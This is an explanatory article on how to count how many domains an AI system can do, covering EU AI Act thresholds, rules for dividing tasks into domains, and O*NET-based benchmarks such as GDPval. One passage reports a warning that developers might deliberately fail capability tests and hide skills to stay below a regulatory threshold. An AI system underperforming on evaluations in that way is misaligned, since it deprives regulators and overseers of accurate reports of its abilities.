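# Dividing and weighting domains when counting how many things an AI system can do

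## What a breadth count is and who wants one

People who build and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort systems into narrow ones, which do one kind of work, and general ones, which do many. Few people dispute that a chess program is narrow and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is general, but other systems are harder to place. In its April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising AI models, gave the example of a large model trained only on computer code. The office put this model on the narrow side because coding is all the model can do competently. On a list of ten fields such as law, medicine, translation and software, the model would pass in one. A software company's list of ten might instead include drafting new programs, finding bugs, writing tests, querying databases and translating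 between programming languages, and the same model could well pass nine of the ten.

A breadth count is the number, or the weighted share, of listed domains in which a system reaches a pass mark. A domain is a group of tasks that the person counting treats as one unit ("software" on the first list, "finding bugs" on the second). For a list of n domains, with a score s and a weight w for each, the count as a share is

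B = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where c is 1 for a domain in which the score reaches the pass mark and 0 for a domain in which it does not. With equal weights, B is just the fraction of domains passed. To get from B to a verdict, somebody also has to pick a cut-off, the value at which a system counts as general.

Anyone counting breadth has five choices to make before running a test: the list of domains, its grain (how finely it divides the work), the pass mark, the weights and the cut-off. Suppose a system scores 88 in translation, 74 in contract review, 71 in programming, 52 in medical diagnosis and 45 in bookkeeping. The person counting starts with a pass mark of 70, equal weights and a cut-off of one half, then changes one choice at a time.

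| Choice changed | Calculation | Count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/5 | 60% | General |
| List: route planning, which the system fails, replaces translation | 2/5 | 40% | Narrow |
| Grain: bookkeeping becomes invoicing, payroll and tax returns, and the system fails all three | 3/7 | 43% | Narrow |
| Pass mark: 75 instead of 70 | 1/5 | 20% | Narrow |
| Weights: diagnosis and bookkeeping count double | 3/7 | 43% | Narrow |
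| Cut-off: two thirds instead of one half | 3/5 | 60% | Narrow |

The numbers are invented, and most of these changes would not affect the result for a system that passed everything or nothing. But none of the changes is far-fetched or alters the system.

### The European Union's line and its proxies

The European Union's AI Act contains the most prominent legal line of this kind. Under Article 3(63), an AI model is "general-purpose" if it shows "significant generality" and is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Companies that put such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

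That phrase comes close to describing a breadth count. "Distinct" depends on how finely tasks are divided, "competently" on the pass mark for each task, and "wide range" on the cut-off for how many tasks a system must pass. The legislators didn't set a number for any of these or attach a list of tasks.

They did give a hint about size in recital 98 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law), where they wrote that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, typically by predicting the next or missing piece. The recital uses a model's size and training in place of a measure of what it can do.

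The Commission went further in that direction with the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It considered a list of tasks and judged that a precise one was "not feasible", given how many uses these models have. It also wanted a test that small companies could apply to themselves cheaply. The guidelines therefore contain an indicative criterion with two parts: the developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train the model, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. For many language models a developer can estimate the first part as

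C ≈ 6 × P × D

with C the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with exactly one billion parameters crosses the line after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality, and two of the eight unnamed reference models in its annex support this. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the one billion that recital 98 mentions. It was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which falls short of the compute criterion. The other has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which meets the criterion. One could reconcile the first case with the recital by arguing that 3.3 trillion tokens is not "a large amount of data", though that argument seems weak. Neither test requires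 examining what the models can do.

In its April consultation, the AI Office had proposed a figure of 10²² FLOP, also reasoning that this was typical for a model with a billion parameters. In July the Commission raised the figure tenfold, explaining that several of the earlier reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits and did not represent what the Act should cover. The 3.8-billion-parameter model meets the April figure but not the July one.

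The exceptions to the criterion still require counting tasks. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it cannot perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model that falls below it is general-purpose if it can. The Commission gives examples of imaginary models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Those that only transcribe speech, sharpen images or make sound effects are not general-purpose, because each does a "narrow set of tasks".

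No one needs a formal count to agree that a speech transcriber is narrow, but music models are a less obvious case. The Commission treats a model that generates songs from text prompts and lyrics as potentially narrow, while it regards text-to-image models as able to serve a wide range of tasks because they can produce so many kinds of picture. A music model can produce a lullaby, an advertising jingle and a film score. Whether those count as one task or three depends on how finely tasks are divided, and the Commission has divided them more finely for pictures than for music without giving a reason. The code-only model does not appear among the final examples, and a footnote specifies that "text" includes code. A developer who trains such a model above the threshold and thinks it narrow would have to argue from the tasks it can do, without an official list of tasks to refer to.

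The criterion was meant to be easy to apply, and it is. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited a tally by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models at that level of compute, with another 126 possibly above it. The threshold appears not to have changed since then. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July 2026, still gives it as 10²³. In future, the Commission may also take into account benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which are a more direct measure, though in April 2025 the AI Office thought them "too immature". The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, set up a pool of experts to advise on how to categorise models.

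Elsewhere, the EU AI Act does list the number of tasks as a separate factor. General-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, carry extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this class, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. In doing so, it must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which include "the number of tasks without additional training" and a model's adaptability to new, distinct tasks, as well as parameters, data, compute, business users and others. The annex doesn't weight the criteria or set a minimum number of tasks. The criteria are used only to decide whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk, not whether a model is general-purpose.

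Compute thresholds also become outdated, which is a reason to want a measure of breadth that does not depend on them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass an EU compute threshold dating from 2023, presumably the 10²⁵ one. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

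### Proposals to count tasks directly

While the Act was still in draft, several people outside the EU institutions tried to define general-purpose AI by what it can do, because the draft definition of the time did little to separate general-purpose systems from others. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) reports that in one survey, 45% of European start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under that definition, and another 13% were not sure.

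The most literal breadth count came from Nicolas Moës, writing for the policy organisation The Future Society in 2022. He proposed calling a system general-purpose if it could reasonably be foreseen to carry out, without substantial modification, a broad range of tasks, "e.g., ≥ 10", from an official EU list. Moës offered this as a temporary definition, and the ten was only an example. He preferred to require a score above some percentage, which he left blank, on a standard EU test suite for generality.

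No official EU list existed, so Uuk and colleagues went through candidates for one. They found about 19,500 task statements and 300 broader work activities in O*NET, a database of occupations, and 213 tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models. Ten tasks would be 0.05% of the task statements, 3.3% of the work activities and 4.7% of the BIG-bench tasks. They also pointed to the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, and named seven of its broad categories, such as vision, speech and language. No system could reach ten on a list of only those seven. Moës's number has no meaning until somebody settles the list, which his proposal left to the EU.

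Counting was one of four approaches that Uuk and colleagues compared:

- Quantity: how many distinct tasks a system can in principle perform.
- Performance: how well it performs them. A crude autocomplete program could in principle write a complex report, but it would write it badly, so a bare count of possible tasks casts too wide a net.
- Adaptability: how easily it learns new tasks, from a few examples or from further training.
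- Emergence: whether it gains abilities that smaller versions lacked, as its developer increases its size, data or compute.

In the formula above, quantity supplies the list and performance supplies the pass mark. A count taken on one day can miss adaptability. Uuk and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on the language model GPT-3. It had one official purpose, but players found prompts that gave them the rest of GPT-3's abilities. A tester who counted only the advertised use would have recorded one domain. Emergence seems the weakest of the four as a legal test, as Uuk and colleagues more or less concede, because nobody can reliably identify it in advance and a system without it may still be general.

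They recommended using all four together, and would class a system as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any one. Under this generous rule, a system with few current skills would still qualify if it learned new ones easily. That covers the AI Dungeon case, but would also include more systems than a count alone. They also warned that developers might fail tests on purpose to stay under a threshold. This is easier with a count than with a compute figure, because a company can hide a skill during a test and sell it afterwards, but cannot as easily understate the compute it used. The final Act contains no numerical threshold for any of the four, although number of tasks and adaptability both remain as factors in Annex XIII.

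### Proposals to allow only narrow systems

Under the AI Act, the line between narrow and general AI determines which duties a company has. Some campaigners want a similar line to determine what anyone may build at all, and misplacing that line would have far more serious consequences.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made one such proposal in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems strong in only one or two of these would face lighter rules, so a very broad system with little autonomy could avoid the strictest ones. He would back the scheme with limits on computing power. Someone would still have to decide when generality is high, and a breadth count is one obvious way to do that.

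The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long argued against building superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement in 2025 that relies on limits on compute rather than a breadth count. Its signatories would ban training runs above a fixed ceiling and monitor smaller ones, with exemptions for narrow systems in particular fields, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Officials would approve each field by name, so they would not need to count what a system can do, but they would still have to decide where a field ends. A medical model that reads scans, summarises research papers and writes its own analysis code might be one permitted system or three, and a developer could put several permitted systems behind a single interface and sell them as one product.

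## Deciding when two tasks belong to different domains

The occupational database O*NET treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. Uuk and colleagues cite this pair as an example of tasks that could just as well be grouped together. A system that writes competent policy memos would score two on O*NET's list and one on a list that merged the entries. Uuk and colleagues advise anyone writing a list to keep overlap low and to describe tasks abstractly enough to be meaningful but concretely enough to apply. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't determine which tasks to merge.

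There are at least six rules for doing so. Two tasks belong to the same domain if:

- Institution: the same job code, university department or similar body covers both.
- Format: both take the same kind of input and call for the same kind of output.
- Ability: both demand the same underlying abilities.
- Covariance: the systems that do well at one also do well at the other.
- Transfer: training a system on one makes it better at the other.
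- Consequence: competence in either enables the same kind of harm or benefit.

Policy advice is an easy case for most of these. Three harder pairs are Python and Java programming, chess and Go, and a virology exam and laboratory troubleshooting. The exam has written questions about how viruses work, while troubleshooting means finding out why an experiment failed and what to change.

### Institution and format

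The institutional rule is attractive because the lists already exist and somebody else maintains them. A legislator can also cite one without taking a position on how AI works. But institutions sort work for purposes such as pay, teaching and statistics, and their lists can repeat the same activity. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) broke O*NET's tasks into pairs of a verb and an object, such as "store supplies". Only 15,989 of the 40,825 pairs were different. They then re-sorted the activities by function (creating, modifying, storing or transferring something) instead of by industry, because they expected similar functions to suit similar AI.

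Institutions draw the boundaries between domains differently. O*NET separates recommending from advising, but an economics department would teach both. A virology department covers both facts about viruses and lab work, though an employer may hire a scientist for the knowledge and a technician for the lab work. Chess and Go have separate federations, but that is little evidence that the games need different skills.

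Format is easier to observe, and it often determines what a system can attempt, so a text-only model cannot inspect a photograph of a failed cell culture. The European Commission's criterion for general-purpose models already relies partly on format, since it includes the kind of output a model can generate as well as compute. But format is a crude way to divide tasks, because it puts policy advice and Java programming in one domain when both are text.

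Sorting tasks by format can also split a single skill into several domains. *ChessQA* (2025) describes two earlier tests that gave models the same chess positions as text and as pictures of the board, and the scores consistently differed. Sorting by format would count these as two domains. It's also unclear how finely to divide formats. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested over 50 language models and found that their chess results varied widely with the layout of the prompt and conversation, but presumably nobody wants a separate domain for every layout.

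### Ability and covariance

Sorting by ability means grouping tasks that require similar abilities, such as memory, planning or spatial reasoning. If it works, a short list of abilities could predict results on untested tasks. Python and Java would share a domain, and so would chess and Go, which both require looking ahead and recognising patterns on a board. The virology exam and troubleshooting would be in different domains, because the exam mostly requires recall and troubleshooting requires diagnosis.

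A task's demands depend on the person or system doing it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compared AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with Stockfish, a leading chess program. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, yet AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. It made up for the smaller search by relying more on a trained network to pick out promising moves. A human expert's analysis of what chess requires would not describe either program very well.

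Grouping tasks by covariance avoids this problem because it requires no theory of the task. An evaluator collects scores from many systems and groups the tasks on which the same systems do well (factor analysis does this systematically). But the groups depend on which systems are in the sample. If the sample is five chess programs and five Go programs, each scoring 100 at its own game and 0 at the other, the correlation between chess and Go scores is −1. In a sample of ten language models ranging from weak to strong, the correlation would probably be clearly positive.

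Other games provide some evidence for that guess. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports scores for four language models on 35 games. On one measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.55 in chess and 0.95 in checkers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.25 in both, and the other two models scored zero in both. The models ranked in a similar order in most games, although Flash beat Pro 0.85 to 0.20 in a game called beatMania. Stronger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so a covariance rule applied to language models risks merging most of the list.

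Covariance also comes in degrees, as do ability and transfer, while a list of domains has to put each task somewhere. Suppose tasks A and B have a correlation of 0.7, and so do B and C. The correlation between A and C then lies in the range

0.7 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51

or anywhere from −0.02 to 1. A designer who merges tasks with a correlation above 0.6 would put A with B and B with C, and might find that A and C have nothing to do with each other. The scores can't determine whether to merge all three or which neighbour B should join.

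### Transfer

Transfer is closer to a causal test than covariance is, because the experimenter trains a system on one task and observes how well it does on another. Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) did this in *Taskonomy* for 26 computer vision tasks, such as finding edges, estimating depth and classifying scenes. They trained a network on each task and froze it. Then they trained a small add-on, with little data, to solve a different task using the frozen network. If the add-on did well, they treated the tasks as close.

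The researchers trained about 3,000 add-ons, using 47,886 hours of processor time, and found that the tasks formed groups much like the ones people would expect, such as 2D tasks, 3D tasks and tasks about the meaning of a scene. The results hardly changed when the researchers varied the size of the networks or the amount of data. Transfer between two tasks could be stronger in one direction. For example, learning the orientation of surfaces helped with depth more than the reverse.

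A follow-up study gives less support for using such experiments to define domains. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (Standley, Zamir and colleagues, 2019) used the same images but trained one network on two tasks at once, then compared it with two half-size networks trained on one task each. Of the five tasks used, depth and surface orientation had been the closest pair in the earlier experiment, but they did slightly worse on average when trained together than when trained separately. Across all ten pairs, the correlation between the old and new measures of closeness was −0.12. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a relation (a 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.55), but a strong positive one is unlikely. With a larger network, the pattern of which tasks helped which changed almost completely.

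Transfer between subjects is similarly lopsided in language models. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 problems in maths, science, logic or puzzles, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training on maths raised maths accuracy by 26 points, and training on any other subject raised it nearly as much, by 18 to 24 points. Accuracy on logic rose by 77 points after training on logic but only 4 to 13 after training on another subject. The order of training also mattered. The model reached 41% in science when it trained on maths before science, but 25% when it trained on science first.

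*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other domains improved performance in maths, code and science but did little for logic, simulation and tables. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse.

*Scaling Laws for Code* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how training on one programming language affects prediction error on another. The study trained models on 64 billion tokens of one language, then either repeated those tokens or added 64 billion from a second language. Adding Python cut the error on Java by 0.054, about 6%. Adding Java cut the error on Python by 0.010, just over 1%. Java gained far more from C# (0.186), while each of the other five languages slightly increased the error on Python. A rule based strictly on transfer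 would group Java with C# before grouping it with Python, and might leave Python by itself. Two tasks can't share a domain in only one direction, so the designer has to decide whether to average the two gains or require both to be large.

Whether chess and Go count as different domains depends on the kind of system. DeepMind used the same AlphaZero algorithm for both but trained a separate copy from scratch for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) reused a method for connecting a language model to a chess program, but had to replace the chess program with a Go program. A trained network's skill may sometimes transfer between games, since *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues,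 2021) transferred networks between some different board games by matching the parts of each game's representation.

Training language models on games has improved them at tasks that look quite unlike games. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that chess training raised a model's scores on tests of programming, competition maths and logic puzzles. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra performance by 21.8%. These results seem to put chess nearer to algebra than to Go, though that comparison unfairly sets language models against special-purpose networks. A designer who wanted one transfer-based list for both kinds of system would still face this problem.

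### Consequence

The consequence rule sorts tasks by what people could do with a system that does them well, which is usually what a regulator cares about. It gives a good reason to separate the virology exam from troubleshooting experiments. The exam mostly tests knowledge that is also in textbooks, while a system that can troubleshoot could help someone complete an experiment that would otherwise have failed, whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. The rule groups Python with Java because people can build much the same software in either, and chess with Go because skill at either game does little to help people cause harm.

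A designer needs a theory of harm before applying this rule, and people will disagree about that theory. The rule also puts very different skills in one domain. Writing a convincing fraudulent email and finding a flaw in a bank's software can both help a thief steal money, but a system might be good at one and useless at the other. It would then be unclear whether the system had passed in that domain.

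The table shows how the four pairs come out.

| Rule | Recommending and advising | Python and Java | Chess and Go | Virology exam and troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Different in O*NET, same at a university | Same | Different | Same at a university |
| Format | Same | Same | Same as written moves, different for AlphaZero | Different, unless troubleshooting is a written test |
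| Ability | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Covariance | Same | Probably same | Different among specialist programs, probably same among language models | Probably same if both are written |
| Transfer | Same | Closer for Java than for Python | Different for AlphaZero, unclear for language models | Unclear |
| Consequence | Same | Same | Same | Different |

Experiments support the transfer entries for programming and for AlphaZero. Most of the other entries are judgements, and those in the virology column are especially open to dispute.

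### Whether there is a fact of the matter

A realist about domains would say that some of these groupings are correct and others are mistakes. The most developed version of this idea comes from the philosophy of biology, where Richard Boyd described species as "homeostatic property clusters". Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives three conditions for such a cluster: the properties tend to occur together, causal mechanisms keep them together, and the boundaries may be fuzzy. Members of a species share many features because of common ancestry and reproduction, and hybrids don't make the species less real.

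Reynolds applies this idea to general intelligence as a whole. As an example of a mechanism, he describes how a person whose working memory gets worse under stress compensates by directing attention more carefully and drawing on existing knowledge. The idea also extends to a single domain. Programming would be a real domain if its skills tended to occur together and something, perhaps a shared internal representation of loops and variables, kept them together when conditions changed.

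If each domain reflects a single underlying mechanism, then grouping tasks by ability, covariance or transfer should produce roughly the same groups. The evidence is mixed. Zamir and colleagues found groups that were stable and matched intuition, as a realist would hope. Standley and colleagues later measured closeness slightly differently and got different results.

A more serious difficulty is that abilities may group together for different reasons in different kinds of system. Brain development and schooling help group human abilities, while in language models the grouping may depend largely on the mix of training data. *When Domains Interact* suggests that logic and puzzles may stand apart because the model saw little of them in its original training. If so, a developer could remove the boundary around logic by adding more of that data.

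Conventionalists think that people divide tasks into domains to suit a purpose, and that several lists can be equally correct. Cai and colleagues take roughly this view of their own work. They don't claim that their smallest units are uniquely correct, since people can often break work down in many ways, and they file "transfer information" both under acting on information and under interacting with others. Some lists still suit a given purpose better than others. For predicting where AI will be useful next, a list sorted by function should do better than one sorted alphabetically. The philosopher Carl Craver argued in 2009 that purposes enter even the realist's account, because somebody has to decide which mechanisms matter and where each one ends.

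Cognitive scientists have had a similar argument about categories such as memory, attention and language. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined Broca's area, a brain region that researchers had long associated with language. Using a database of brain-imaging studies, he calculated that activity there should raise an observer's confidence from 50% to only 69% that a person is doing a language task. In 2010 Michael Anderson, a philosopher of cognitive science, reported that a typical large region of the cortex was active in about nine of eleven kinds of task.

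Poldrack and Anderson drew different conclusions from findings like these. Poldrack wanted researchers to write their categories down formally and revise them as data came in, which assumes there is a better list to find. Anderson doubted that the familiar categories would map onto the brain, and suggested describing each brain region by its profile of activity across many tasks. Psychologists kept using "memory" and "attention" anyway, because the categories help them plan experiments and treat patients.

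Unlike neuroscientists, AI researchers can retrain a network from scratch on one task and test it on another. But they also have to account for systems as different as AlphaZero and a chatbot, which have far less in common than two human brains. The experiments so far suggest that tasks may form real clusters within one family of systems, but they don't support a single list of domains for every family, which a law about general AI would need.

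### Choosing a rule for a purpose

A designer should therefore state what the count is for before choosing how to sort the tasks. If the aim is to find out how much of the economy a system could affect, institutional categories make sense despite their repetition, because people are hired, trained and licensed by occupation. Someone who wants to predict performance on untested tasks needs to sort by covariance or transfer, measured on systems like the ones under test and remeasured when those systems change. Ability is the natural choice for comparing a system with a human mind. A regulator worried about misuse should sort by consequence, and one who only needs to know what inputs and outputs a product can handle can sort by format.

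The designer should also apply the same rule to the whole list, or at least say where the rule changes. The AI Index headings that Uuk and colleagues considered include formats (computer vision and speech), a training method (reinforcement learning) and a field (AI for science). Under these headings, a system trained by reinforcement learning to interpret microscope images could score three points for one skill.

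## Using a list of occupations and work tasks

AI researchers who sort tasks by institution often start from O*NET, which the US Department of Labor sponsors and job seekers use to find suitable work.

### How O*NET is built

O*NET divides jobs into families, occupations and tasks. It also groups the same tasks by the kind of activity they involve, whichever job they come from.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses accountants as an example of the first way. Accountants belong to the job family "business and financial operations", and one of their tasks is to prepare adjusting journal entries, which correct a company's books. The table also shows the second way. Its last three examples only illustrate how broad each level is, and O*NET can file one task under several activities.

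| Level | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Job family | 23 | Business and financial operations |
| Occupation | About 1,000 | Accountants |
| Task | About 19,000 | Prepare adjusting journal entries |
| Detailed work activity | About 2,000 | Prepare financial documents |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | Prepare financial documents, reports or budgets |
| Generalized work activity | 41 | Document and record information |

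Any row could serve as the list for a breadth count. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, chose the 332 intermediate activities to study what people use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for. They wanted entries specific enough to be informative but general enough to apply across occupations. Each O*NET task is written for one occupation, so a chat about drafting a polite refusal could match tasks in dozens of jobs. The activity "getting information," by contrast, is so broad that it covers both reading a gauge and searching case law.

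Even at the intermediate level, people disagree about which entry fits. Tomlinson and colleagues had a language model label conversations and compared its labels with those of human annotators. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.51 between two humans and about 0.40 between the model and a human. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to unclear boundaries between activities and say many cases have no clear right answer.

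They then calculated a score for each occupation that resembles a weighted breadth count:

a = sum over the occupation's activities of (p × c × s × w)

Here p is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise, c is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task, s is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w is the activity's importance to the occupation. Suppose a job has three activities with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two meet the 0.05% threshold. If c and s are 0.9 and 0.6 for the first activity and 0.8 and 0.5 for the second, the score is 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.39, whereas a plain weighted count would give 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

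The researchers set the 0.05% threshold so that as few occupations as possible would have all or none of their activities above it. That suits their purpose of comparing occupations, whose ranking hardly changes with other thresholds. But the absolute scores do change, and a law that separates general from narrow systems needs an absolute score. The method also measures use instead of ability, so it counts a skill as a failure if nobody asks for it.

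### Tests built from the list

OpenAI used O*NET to build GDPval, a test of how well models do work that employers pay for. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, explain how they chose the occupations:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), such as manufacturing, finance and government.
2. They had a language model label each O*NET task as digital or not, and kept the occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks were digital. Tasks counted for more if O*NET rated them as more relevant, important or frequent.
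3. Within each sector, they kept the five remaining occupations with the highest total wages.

This produced 44 occupations instead of 45 because the list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) has only four retail occupations. Total wages depend on the number of workers as well as their pay, so order clerks and customer service representatives appear alongside lawyers and financial managers.

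Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same field compared a model's work with a human's, without knowing which was which, on the 220 tasks (five per occupation) that OpenAI published. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include ties, and Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also has a figure for wins alone.

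OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.5. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, called GDPval-AA. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that in an early version, an AI judge compared the work of two models, and the results were turned into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866. Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale in September, so older ratings may not be comparable. Ratings based on contests between models can't show whether a model matches a professional.

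OpenAI's percentages do allow that comparison, but they are averages over tasks and not counts of occupations. Suppose a model passes in an occupation if its work is at least as good as the human's in half the comparisons. If all 44 occupations count equally, Claude Opus 4.1's average of 47.6% is compatible with any number of passes from 0 to 41. GPT-5.5's average narrows the range. If it passed in k occupations with perfect scores and fell just short of 50% in the rest, then

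100k + 50(44 − k) > 44 × 84.9

so k must be at least 31. GPT-5.5 therefore passed in between 31 and 44 occupations, and finding out how many would require the results for each one.

A pass also means less than the name of the occupation suggests. GDPval includes registered nurses, but OpenAI's example of a nursing task is writing a care plan. Patwardhan and colleagues say they left out manual work, communication between people, and tasks that depend on proprietary software or a lot of tacit knowledge. Each task allows one attempt and comes with full instructions, whereas a lawyer might spend the first day finding out what the client wants.

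In June 2026, Sun, Han and colleagues published *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of AI agents (systems that operate a computer themselves) intended to have broader coverage and longer tasks. They started with all 1,016 entries in O*NET's occupation data and had a language model screen them for professional work that can be done at a computer and has objectively checkable results. Merging variants of the same job left 117 occupation codes. They grouped these by field, method and work product into 51 subdomains, and an occupation could appear in more than one. They then added four subdomains for new kinds of digital work that official job lists don't yet include. The 55 subdomains fall into 13 domains and contain 1,490 tasks based on projects that professionals had already completed.

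One part of the test, with one task from each of 55 subdomains, comes close to a literal breadth count. An agent passes a task only if it gets full marks. The researchers' own agent program, running GPT-5.5, passed 13 of the 55 tasks (23.6%), and its average score with partial credit was 41.1%. But one task is a small sample of a subdomain, so an agent that could do half the tasks in a subdomain would pass or fail there by chance.

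GPT-5.5 therefore gets 85% on GDPval and 24% on *Agents' Last Exam*, although both are based on O*NET and compare AI with professional work. GDPval measures how often professionals like the model's work at least as much as a colleague's, while *Agents' Last Exam* measures how often the model gets everything in a longer project right. Newer models do better on *Agents' Last Exam* too. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, and gmagazine reports that OpenAI's announcement gives the score as 52.7 in one place and 53.6 in another, against 40.5 for Claude Fable 5. These are probably averages with partial credit, since Fable 5 averaged about 40 in the original study but got full marks on only 22% of tasks.

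### Which work the tests cover

Researchers can also use a list of all occupations to see what existing tests have missed. Wang and colleagues took 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and had a language model match a sample of 10,288 tasks to O*NET's job families and generalized activities. Humans who checked 90 matches agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

The benchmarks together covered 56.5% of the job side of O*NET and 85.4% of the activity side, which match 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. Coverage looks much broader when counted by activity because a single task usually belongs to only a few kinds of job but can involve many activities. For example, an agent that prepares a sales report has to get information, analyse data and write, all of which also occur in jobs far from sales.

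Coverage is also a generous measure, since a category counts as covered once one task matches it. The number of tasks in each category is much more uneven. Most of the testing concerns computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the test examples fell under management. For law the figures were 70% and 0.3%, and for architecture and engineering 71% and 0.7%. The work activities tested were concentrated in getting information and working with computers, and few involved dealing with other people.

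Wang and colleagues think convenience explains this better than economic value does. It's easy to write instructions for a programming task and check the answer automatically, while a management decision may have unclear goals and take years to prove right or wrong. If a breadth count built from existing tests leaves out domains that have no test, it will mostly contain domains that are easy to check, and models may be better at those because developers can also train on them. If it treats untested domains as failures, no system can score well on the job families, however capable it is.

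Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison using their own 55 subdomains. GDPval covers 16 of them, while MMLU, a set of exam questions in academic subjects, covers 26. Sixteen earlier benchmarks combined still miss 13 subdomains. *Agents' Last Exam* covers all 55 because its designers drew up the list and then collected tasks for every entry. GDPval covers a larger share of Wang and colleagues' lists, with 11 of 23 job families and 24 of 41 activities.

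The market for AI products is similarly concentrated. Cai and colleagues sorted 13,275 AI applications into their reorganised version of O*NET, and 92% of the applications fell within 6.8% of the activities. Creating information, such as images, videos and text, accounted for 58%. They found no applications for authorising, assigning or conferring. An empty category may mean that AI can't do the work or that customers don't want it to, so these gaps are weaker evidence about ability than a failed test.

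### Whether O*NET makes a good list

O*NET's main advantage is that the people who test AI systems didn't write it. A developer can't define "accountant" to suit its own product, and anyone who doubts a result can look up what the entry contains. O*NET also shares job codes with official statistics on wages and employment, so an evaluator can report how much work a domain represents. Because people already do these tasks for money, professionals can supply the pass mark, as they do in GDPval.

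These advantages apply to the whole database, but evaluators use only part of it. GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam* both started with O*NET and filtered it for digital work, yet they ended up with quite different lists. Each relied on a language model to judge which work counts as digital. A developer that chose its own filter would regain much of the freedom that a public list was supposed to remove.

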